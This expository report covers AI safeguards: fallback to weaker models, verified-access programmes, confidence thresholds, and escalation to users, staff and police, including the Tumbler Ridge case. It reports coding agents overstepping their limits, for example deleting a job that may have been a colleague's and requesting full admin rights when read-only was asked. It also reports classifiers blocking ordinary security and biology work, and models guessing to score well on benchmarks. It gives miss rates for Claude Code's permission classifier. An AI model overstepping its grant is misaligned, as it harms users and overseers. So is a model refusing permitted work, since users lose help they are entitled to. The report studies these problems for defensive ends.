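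Some users discovered the rerouting themselves. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a paying customer says that Codex suddenly became slower and felt different on 12 February. The customer turned on logging and found that GPT-5.2 was answering in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. According to a follow-up comment, the problem came back even after identity verification.

Part of the trouble was a bug that flagged some ordinary users for cyber abuse, which OpenAI appears to have fixed. The company planned to add rerouting notices to all versions of Codex, according to a statement that a user quotes in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. By April, Codex displayed such a notice and the logs named the model that answered. OpenAI could reroute all requests from an account after repeated flags.

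The difference in quality also grew as OpenAI released better models. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* reports that flagged requests to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were still going to GPT-5.2 in April. When a company keeps the same fallback model for several releases, each false positive causes a larger drop in quality.

OpenAI's systems may now block, slow or reroute a suspicious cyber request, and users can still see a message that a fallback model handled it. In the API, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a flagged request to one of the specialist cyber models can instead return an error called "cyber_policy". OpenAI may also temporarily cut off access. A developer who wants another model to answer has to arrange it.

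### How often fallback affects users

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, so most people would see fallback only occasionally. But Willison (2026) observed in *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5* that the guardrails triggered often enough for the API to need new mechanisms to handle them.

The average also doesn't show which users were affected. Under the broad launch classifier, a biologist would have been given the weaker model for most professional questions, while a novelist might never have been given it. If a product has specialist users, its developer would learn more from the share of each profession's sessions that fall back than from the overall rate.

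Security work has had similar problems. Anthropic warns people who use Fable 5 for routine cybersecurity tasks to expect high fallback rates. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* collects complaints from users of OpenAI's Codex. One user triggered the safeguard while rearranging the interface of their own program, and another while preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. The guide also lists login code, network protocols and tests of security features as common triggers. The complaints don't give an error rate, but they suggest that the classifiers sometimes reacted more to the code's subject or vocabulary than to its purpose.

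### Tuning fallback without retraining the main model

Safe-completion training changes the model that answers, whereas with fallback a company can leave that model unchanged and adjust the classifier, its threshold, the model that takes over, or the list of people with fewer restrictions. Anthropic also considers signs of how trustworthy an account is, and uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow the safeguards.

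Anthropic changed its classifiers twice in Fable 5's first two months. In June, after the Amazon researchers' report, it took about two weeks to train a new cyber classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The August update, by contrast, cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define which biology content the classifier should flag, describing harmless uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, made new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Most of the improvement should be in everyday questions, such as what a lab result means, but doctors should also get more help with clinical work.

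The 85% figure measures how often the system switched models, not how many of those switches were mistakes. Some of the remaining switches are deliberate, because Anthropic keeps what it calls a safety margin, blocking some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. In June it described Fable 5's margin for cybersecurity as much larger than in any earlier launch. Anthropic can adjust the margin within weeks, but it still has to decide how many honest users to inconvenience.

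Dual-use requests remain a problem no matter how good the classifier is. Scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with this kind of work can look the same as an attacker's request.

### Verified access for specialists

When a request doesn't reveal who is asking, a company can vet the user. Verified-access programmes give approved users more permissive safeguards or a more capable model. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, and who may want to fix the flaws or use them to break into a system.

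Verification works by lowering the base rate of harmful requests. In the earlier example, 1 request in 10,000 was harmful, and about 1.9% of flagged requests were harmful. If only 1 in 100,000 requests from verified users were harmful, about 0.19% of the requests flagged by the same classifier would be harmful. It would then make sense to let many more flagged requests through, provided the potential harm was no greater.

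Anthropic's least restricted option is Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with safeguards lifted in some areas. It went first to selected cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also has two programmes open to applications. The Cyber Verification Program loosens the cyber restrictions on some Opus models for defensive work, and the Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to Anthropic's most capable models for internal research.

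OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak and has two levels, Blue and Red. Both reduce refusals for people working on systems they own or have permission to test, and Red also gives access to specialist cyber models. OpenAI warns that approval does not remove every safeguard, so a verified user can still get a refusal or a fallback message.

These programmes leave out many legitimate specialists. To join Daybreak, an individual needs a paid plan, extra account security, an approved physical security key and a successful identity check. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, and the programme isn't available in every region. Support staff can't overturn a failed check or explain what caused it. A technical fault at OpenAI also removed some approved users' access, and they had to reapply with no guarantee of getting it back.

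Anthropic's programmes also have gaps. The life sciences programme verifies organisations, so an independent researcher may be unable to join. Opus 5.5 isn't available through the cyber programme. When US export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic first restored it only to a set of US organisations, so defenders elsewhere had to wait.

Looser rules would help more of these people but make it easier for attackers to get access. OpenAI accepts that its vetting won't stop every malicious applicant, and that banned users may return under new identities. Stolen accounts are also dangerous, which is a good reason to require a physical key even though that requirement excludes some honest people. OpenAI keeps monitoring verified users and can withdraw their access, since nobody can tell from an identity check what someone will do next.

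Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more powerful Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red access. An approved security tester with only Blue access therefore has to choose between a stronger model that refuses more often and a weaker one that refuses less. Other users face much the same compromise when their requests fall back to a less capable model.

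## Responding when the model is unsure of the facts

Passing a question to a weaker model makes little sense when the first model may not know the answer, because the weaker one usually knows less. The system should choose another response based on how likely the answer is to be right, how much harm a mistake would do, and whether the missing information is available elsewhere.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

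Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

This is positive when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides gives p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds t.

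With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, so it should answer. At 70% it can expect to lose 0.2 points and should abstain. This scoring comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, who propose it for tests of AI models. (They print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

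A developer can also derive the threshold from the relative harm of a mistake. If a mistake does k times as much harm as a right answer does good, the threshold is k/(k + 1). That is 50% for a trivia question where the harm and good are equal, and 99% for a drug dose where the harm is 99 times the good. This is the simplest form of the earlier cost rule, with abstention counted as zero.

### Asking the model how confident it is

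The rule requires an estimate of p, and the easiest way to get one is to ask the model for a percentage along with its answer. This works with any model, but the percentage is often too high. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried.

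An error of that size matters most when wrong answers are heavily penalized. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. A model that is right 82% of the time but reports 98% confidence would answer nearly everything and lose about 0.8 points per question, so it would do better to say "I don't know" every time. Rescaling its confidence would correct the average, but GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90% to 100% confidence in almost all of its answers, so its confidence does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

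A confidence score should match how often the model is right, and it should be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A common measure of the second property is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

Even on very hard problems, a model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling, and estimate its chance on each. On the 87 that remained after an audit, the estimates had an AUROC of 0.714.

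A more capable model is not necessarily better at judging its own accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 questions using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several did worse than a calibrated-random baseline. Two models beat the human tester, though a comparison with one person is weak evidence.

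### Comparing repeated answers

Another way to detect doubt is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The disagreement shows that the model was guessing, though any one of the dates might have looked convincing on its own.

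Free-text answers are harder to compare because "Paris" and "the French capital" are different strings with the same meaning. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains a method called semantic entropy. It groups answers that imply each other, adds up the probability in each group and calculates the entropy, −Σ p log p, over the groups. For five equally weighted answers, the entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.50 if four agree and one differs, and 1.61 if all five differ.

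Checking whether a model's answers agree with each other is often a better way to tell if it is right than asking how confident it is. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) compared methods on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, answering questions about tables. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.52, and asking it to judge its own answer reached only 0.57. Semantic entropy and a simpler agreement check, each using five answers, scored about 0.75, as did comparing the model's answers when the table was presented in four different formats.

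An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but far from reliable, since the method still ranks a wrong answer above a right one in about a quarter of pairs. It can also do barely better than chance (0.5). In *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), semantic entropy on a very small Llama model had an AUROC of 0.77 on one dataset and 0.54 on another. Any agreement check will probably miss mistakes that the model has learned well, because the model will repeat them every time.

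Generating five answers also takes about five times as much computation as generating one. A developer might therefore save this check for questions where a mistake would be serious, or combine the two signals. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking for a confidence figure with each repeated answer, then giving more weight to answers that match the majority.

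### Probes of internal activity

Google DeepMind and Anthropic use probes to detect misuse, and developers can also use them to look for factual errors. A developer collects answers labelled right or wrong, records the model's internal activity as a list of numbers u, and fits a list of weights w. The estimated chance of an error is then σ(w·u), where σ maps any number to the range 0 to 1. According to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026), a probe can score the activity just before the model starts to answer or after it has processed the answer. An early score is more useful for deciding whether to look something up, because the system hasn't yet generated a bad answer.

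Probes are also very fast. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) measured 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds per probe, compared with 4.3 seconds to write the answer.

A probe's accuracy depends heavily on the test. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) used probes to find claims that a source text did not support. On news summaries, a probe on Google's Gemma-2-9B reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means it caught every unsupported claim and raised no false alarms. On artificial contradictions, the best probes on the same model reached only 0.70, and the best on a model three times as large reached 0.84. A developer should test a probe on the product's own questions before relying on it.

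*Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that probes could pick out likely errors but that steering the model's internal activity did not correct them. A system that detects a likely error still needs another way to handle the question. Companies that call a model through an API usually can't use either probes or steering.

### Choosing among the responses

The table applies the main responses to somebody who asks when the last train leaves for the airport.

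| Response | When it fits | With the train question |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with stated uncertainty | Confidence is above the threshold but not high, and the user can check | The model gives a time and warns that the timetable may have changed. |
| Only the well-supported part | The model is sure of something less specific | The model says that trains run until late evening, but gives no exact time. |
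| Clarifying question | The doubt is about what the user means | The city has two airports, so the model asks which one. |
| Looking it up | A reliable source is available and worth the wait | The model checks the operator's timetable. |
| Abstention | Confidence is below the threshold and no source is available | The model says it doesn't know and suggests where to find the timetable. |
| Handing over to an expert | A mistake is costly and a person is likely to know better | Engineering works have disrupted the line, so the system passes the question to station staff. |

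Giving only the supported part of an answer is often better than abstaining. In the birthday example, the correct date was in autumn, and a model that knew only this could have said so. A less specific answer is more likely to be right, so it can pass the confidence threshold t when the exact date can't. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response in which it is at least t confident.

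Long answers need trimming because the chance of an error grows with each uncertain claim. If an answer makes ten claims, each 95% likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. With five such claims it is about 77%, just enough to meet a threshold of 75%. Leaving out the least certain claims can therefore do more good than adding a general warning at the end.

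A model that can look something up should need to be surer before it answers from memory. Suppose a search makes the answer 95% reliable, and we subtract 0.1 points for the time and money it takes. With a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer, the expected score after a search is 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.7. Answering from memory beats that only if the model is more than 92.5% sure, whereas it beats "I don't know" at anything above 75%. When search is this reliable and takes so little time and money, a model should hardly ever abstain without trying it. But a search can fail or find a bad source, and then the model has to decide again whether it knows enough to answer.

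Search won't help if the model has misunderstood the question. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, while the model answers about mobiles. Suppose two readings are equally likely and the model knows the answer to each. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that picks one reading will be right half the time and lose 1 point on average. Asking the user which reading they meant only delays the answer a little. If both answers are short, the model can give both, which is probably less annoying than a question.

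Repeated answers can help here too if the developer looks at why they differ. Answers that split between two readings suggest that the question is unclear, while many unrelated dates suggest that the model lacks the information.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. This is the threshold rule with t = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that this is a main reason models keep making things up, since developers train and select models to do well on such tests.

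Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. For the remaining 40, one says "I don't know" and the other guesses, getting 4 right. On an ordinary test, which gives a point for each correct answer and deducts nothing for wrong ones, the guesser wins 64 to 60 despite making 36 false statements. If the test deducted 3 points for each wrong answer, the guesser would score 64 − 108 = −44, and the honest model would still score 60.

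Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong. The tenth gave partial credit, but "I don't know" might still have scored lower than a fair answer with a made-up fact. They therefore doubt that more tests for hallucination (their term for plausible falsehoods) will change much while the main tests reward guessing.

They propose changing how the main tests are scored and stating the threshold, t, in the instructions. A model could then adjust to each test, guessing when t is 0 and holding back when t is 0.9. If the threshold is hidden, cautious and bold models each look bad on some tests, which makes it hard for developers to agree on what good behaviour is.

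The argument about incentives is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of the problem comes from tests. Some errors originate in the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The same paper shows that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training that relies on human ratings can add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, and that reward models learn this preference.

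### How often leading models guess

Current models differ enormously in how often they guess, even though their developers compete on many of the same tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, measures this with questions on subjects such as law, health and software. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

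The company calls this the hallucination rate. It leaves out every question that the model answered correctly, including lucky guesses.

In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were both at 50%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

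A model can have a low rate without knowing much, since one that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%. A model with a high rate can also make few false statements. If a model knows 95 of 100 answers and guesses wrongly on the other 5, its rate is 100%, but it makes fewer mistakes than one that knows 40 and guesses wrongly on 6 of the other 60, which has a rate of 10%.

Real models show a milder version of this. GPT-6.2 Astra got the second-highest share of questions right, after Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guessing rate, and its share of right answers was 10 percentage points lower than Carbon's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares Argon with GPT-6 Astra on the September version of the test, which had different questions. The table shows what those figures mean for 100 questions.

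| | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50 | 63 |
| Guessing rate | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong answers | about 8 | about 19 |
| Score if a mistake costs nothing | 50 | 63 |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 42 | 43 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | about 28 | about 6 |

GPT-6 Astra is the better choice when mistakes are harmless, and Argon is much better when they are serious. The two models are about equal at a penalty of 1, which Artificial Analysis uses for its net score. The instructions did not mention the penalty of 3, and GPT-6 Astra might have guessed less if they had.

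Argon's rate was 15% in September and 4% on the revised questions in October, so figures from different versions of the test aren't comparable. Developers' own figures also need care. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of Astra's evaluation figures and kept changing others after the launch.

Some testers have started to reward models for not guessing. In its main index, Artificial Analysis (2026) now gives a 5% weight to not guessing and a 10% weight to the share of the same questions that a model gets right. This is a small change in the direction Kalai and colleagues proposed.

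### Training models to admit doubt

The simplest way to train abstention is to use the threshold rule as the reward. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a false answer. This reduced hallucinations by 28.9% compared with ordinary reinforcement learning across four sets of knowledge questions.

With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, a model learns to answer only when it is more than 50% confident. That threshold is too low for medical advice and may be too high for brainstorming. With a larger penalty, a model whose early answers are mostly wrong can score best by always abstaining, and might then never learn the answers it could have found. Varying the penalty and stating it in each prompt could teach a model several thresholds.

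Developers can instead reward a model for reporting its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give an answer and a probability q that it was right. The reward was 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the Brier penalty, (q − 1)² for a right answer and q² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

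The expected reward is highest when q = p, so overstating and understating confidence both lower it. At that value of q, the expected reward is p², so the model still gains by finding an answer that is more likely to be correct. Damani and colleagues found that training with this reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of task not used in training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse.

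This approach seems more flexible than rewarding abstention directly. The same model can serve a trivia app and a pharmacy, with a different threshold in each, as long as its confidence remains accurate on the questions those users ask. The approach also needs training questions whose answers a grader can check, which are scarce for the open-ended advice that many users want.

### What users do when a model expresses doubt

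Expressing uncertainty only helps if people rely less on the wrong answers while still relying on the right ones. *I'm Not Sure, But...* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the system used phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", participants agreed with it less often and got more questions right. The researchers attribute the improvement to participants accepting fewer wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

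Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that users trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length didn't make the answer more likely to be right. Users judged the answers more accurately when the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence. A short warning may therefore have little effect when it is attached to a long, confident explanation.

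Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how well the system detects its errors. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right, and the system puts a warning on 15 of the 20 wrong ones and on 20 of the right ones. If users ignore every answer with a warning, they avoid 15 mistakes and lose 20 right answers. They are better off if a mistake does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, but worse off if the harm and good are equal. If the system warned about every answer, the warnings would not help users decide which ones to check.

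### Handing uncertain cases to an expert

The best evidence on handing cases over to a person comes from medical imaging. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses past cases to learn when an AI's score is more reliable than a doctor's reading. For each new scan, the system either accepts the AI's result or leaves the decision to a doctor.

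On data from UK breast screening, the system produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual process, in which two readers examine each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It missed no more cancers than that process did, and it cut clinicians' workload by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial AI tools the researchers tried.

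These results come from replaying old cases, not from live use, and the AI tools gave a score for one well-defined condition. A chatbot faces many kinds of question, and its confidence is harder to calibrate. It should still follow the same principle and hand over the cases that an expert is more likely than the model to get right. These are not always the cases where the model is least confident, because some of those are just as hard for the expert.

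A system that hands a doubtful case to an expert should probably withhold its own best guess until the expert has formed a view. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), people judged wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred to them. They did better when they knew that the AI had deferred but did not see its prediction. The system also has to leave the expert enough time to judge each case, which limits how many it can hand over.

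## Bringing in a person

A doctor is the obvious person to judge a doubtful scan. With most other alarms, somebody first has to decide whom to ask. The user knows what they meant, company staff can look at the whole account, and only someone outside, such as the police or a relative, can check on someone in person. These people also respond at different speeds.

| Escalation | Who decides | How fast | What they see |
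|---|---|---|---|
| To the user | The person who gave the agent its task | Seconds if they are at the screen, otherwise whenever they return | The action that the agent wants to take |
| To company staff | A trained reviewer, and an investigator in serious cases | A few minutes to read a short case, plus the time it spends in the queue | The flagged messages, the conversation around them and the account's past behaviour |
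| To an outside party | Company staff decide whether to make contact, and the police, parent or friend decides what to do | Usually slowest, because staff review comes first | Part of the chat record for police; a brief notice for a parent |

### Asking the user to approve an action

An alarm about an agent often comes before the agent has done any harm, so the system can still stop the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, describes a case where the user was clearly the right person to ask. The user told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to a colleague, and the agent could have checked by asking the user a short question.

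In its original default mode, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs commands or changes files. The agent waits for an answer, so work stops while the user is away. Asking also protects users only if they read the request. Users accepted 93% of these requests when Anthropic wrote its first account, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command, although approving it had no effect. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's permission classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared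 early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that a command is safe. If users approve 86.4% of dangerous commands and 97% of harmless ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. The classifier allowed 11% of the dangerous commands in this study and 99.6% of harmless actions in an earlier test, so its approval lowers the odds by about 89%. These are rough estimates because the figures come from different groups and tasks, but the gap is large.

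The study probably understates how careful people are with their own work. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and a senior engineer about to change a live database would presumably read more closely. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that stop less often are more useful to its customers.

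Data from real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Too many permission requests can also lead people to switch the checks off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses these requests. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Some of those rejections are presumably about taste, not safety, but people seem to pay more attention when judging a whole plan. A developer could have the model ask for approval of the plan, then interrupt again only for actions that are hard to reverse.

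### Returning a blocked action to the agent

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps in October.

The agent can read files without a check, and it can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes later. Most other actions go to a two-stage classifier, including shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons about the case in writing before deciding. Both stages see the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive one could sway the decision.

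The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised the action itself, not just the goal behind it. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a software project). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode would block the deletion because it was irreversible and the request was vague.

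| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, among 52 real cases where an agent went too far | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions allowed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the mistaken blocks, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use, but it is based on about 9 of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

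In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Developers can reduce this problem by having the agent state the specific consequence when it asks for consent.

When auto mode blocks an action, the task continues. The agent receives the reason for the block and an instruction to respect the boundary and look for a safer approach. In one case inside Anthropic, a user asked for read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but auto mode detected the mismatch. The agent can often fix this kind of mistake without help, since a narrower role would do what the user wanted.

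False positives do much less harm when a block doesn't end the task. Suppose an agent takes 500 harmless actions and each has a 0.4% chance of being blocked by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one block is 1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or about 87%. Ending the task at the first block would therefore ruin most long tasks. If the agent can try another approach, the same error usually adds one step.

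### Stopping after repeated blocks

Telling the agent that its action was blocked works only when the agent can find an acceptable approach. Auto mode stops after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session and asks the user. If the agent is running without a screen, so it can't ask, the process ends. A limit is necessary because the classifier could make a mistake on each further attempt.

The two limits catch different problems. Three consecutive blocks suggest that the agent is stuck on a goal it shouldn't pursue, or that the classifier keeps misclassifying its actions. At a 0.4% error rate, if errors were independent, the classifier would block three harmless actions in a row only about once in 16 million tries. The real chance is surely higher, since a second attempt tends to resemble the first. Twenty blocks in a session can happen by chance, because at the same error rate an agent would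 reach that total after about 5,000 harmless actions on average. A developer whose agents run for days might do better to count blocks as a share of recent actions.

To understand why an AI model was blocked three times, the person who takes over needs to see the original request, all three attempts and the reasons they were blocked. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

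### Sending the case to company staff

Asking for a user's approval doesn't protect anyone if the user is planning harm. For suspected violence, OpenAI describes a process in which automated systems flag a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context, along with any pattern of behaviour over time. The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a violation that leads to a ban, or send it on for deeper investigation. Investigators then assess the risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban.

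OpenAI contacts the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. But in *Helping people when they need it most*, from August 2025, it said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Those users get the crisis resources described earlier, and in some cases somebody close to them gets a message.

Staff review takes a lot of labour. Suppose a company's safeguards raise 100,000 alarms a day and a reviewer spends three minutes on each. The reviews would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 eight-hour shifts. Filling those shifts seven days a week would take 875 people working five days each, before allowing for holidays or sick leave.

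A figure of 100,000 alarms is plausible for the largest services. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week have ChatGPT conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If each of them triggered one alarm a week, that would be over 140,000 a day. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to review millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

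Three minutes is also too short for many cases. One conversation discussed below ran to more than a million words, which would take about 67 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A reviewer could start from a summary, but a summary can leave out the joke or fiction that makes an alarming sentence harmless.

A stronger automatic check can reduce the load. If it sent reviewers only 5% of the 100,000 alarms, they could spend 20 minutes on each of the remaining 5,000 cases and need only about 208 shifts. The check would also discard some real cases, so the company should have people review a random sample of what it discards. Sorting cases by urgency matters too, because a correct decision about an imminent attack won't help if it comes a week late.

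### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in British Columbia, Canada. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to people interviewed for The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI staff reviewed the account and considered alerting the police. The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

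On 10 February 2026, about eight months later, a mass shooting took place at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that police alleged Van Rootselaar, then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 before taking her own life. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI.

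Canadian ministers met OpenAI's leaders on 24 February. Evan Solomon, the minister for artificial intelligence, said Canadians expect companies to promptly pass on credible warnings of violence. Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quotes him expressing disappointment that OpenAI had brought no substantial new measures.

Two days later, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Solomon. O'Leary (2026) explained that reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral in June 2025. From what they could see then, they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. She also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who returned, but the company found this account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public.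 It then gave the account to the police.

In this case, the first alarm worked and reached a person. The dispute is about what OpenAI's staff should have done next. Requiring the danger to be imminent seems a poor fit for an attack that came eight months later. Someone can be seriously dangerous without having chosen a date, and an early warning gives police and families more time to act.

But it isn't clear that the decision was unreasonable given the evidence at the time. The public has never seen the conversations, so outsiders can't compare them with the many violent stories and angry messages that don't lead to violence. And no one knows what the police would have done with a referral.

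### How OpenAI changed its criteria

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its referral criteria several months before the letter, with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Reviewers can now find a risk of imminent violence even if the user hasn't discussed the target, the means and the timing. Under the new criteria, she said, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

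That admission is important, but it is easier to make with hindsight. Reviewers must apply the same criteria to everyone who writes something similar, and most of those people will never attack anyone. A company that loosens its criteria could also re-examine recent bans under the new ones, but O'Leary doesn't mention doing so.

OpenAI also committed in the letter to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, so that referrals reach the right people quickly, and to improve its detection of banned users who open new accounts. It would periodically reassess the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence, and would direct distressed users to more local help.

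### Lawsuits, legislation and referral numbers

Seven families of victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence (The Verge, *Tumbler Ridge families are suing OpenAI*, 2026). In September 2026, OpenAI asked the court in California to dismiss dozens of claims over the shooting. It argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are.

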